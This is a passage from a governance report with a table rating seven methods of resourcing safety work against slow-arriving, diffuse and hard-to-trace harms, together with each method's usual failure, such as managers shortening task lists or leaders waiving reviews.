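The methods work best together, because each handles some features of slow-failing risks better than others. The ratings below are judgements made on the assumption that the company follows each method honestly.

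| Method | Harm comes late | Harm is spread thinly | Harm is hard to trace to a decision | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Good: the money arrives before any harm | Good: nobody has to complain first | Good: nobody has to prove a cause | Managers relabel other work or quietly withhold the resources |
| Workload sizing | Good if the list includes work between launches | Fair: someone must add tasks that follow users | Good: it counts tasks, which are visible | Managers shorten the list |
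| Leading indicators | Good: they worsen before the harm | Fair: most of them track the company's own work | Fair: they show a shortage but not its effect | Nobody has to act on them |
| Marginal risk reduction | Poor: discounting shrinks late losses | Poor unless the firm counts other people's losses | Poor: it needs probabilities that nobody knows | False precision |
| Gates | Poor unless permission expires | Poor after release | Good: someone has to sign | Leaders waive or weaken the review |
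| Legal duties | Fair: some reports recur | Fair under the EU's Code, poor under California's law | Fair: they create records | "Appropriate" resources can mean almost anything |
| Embedded assessors | Fair: most visits are short | Fair: their scope may leave users out | Good if they can see records and talk freely to staff | The company controls access and publication |
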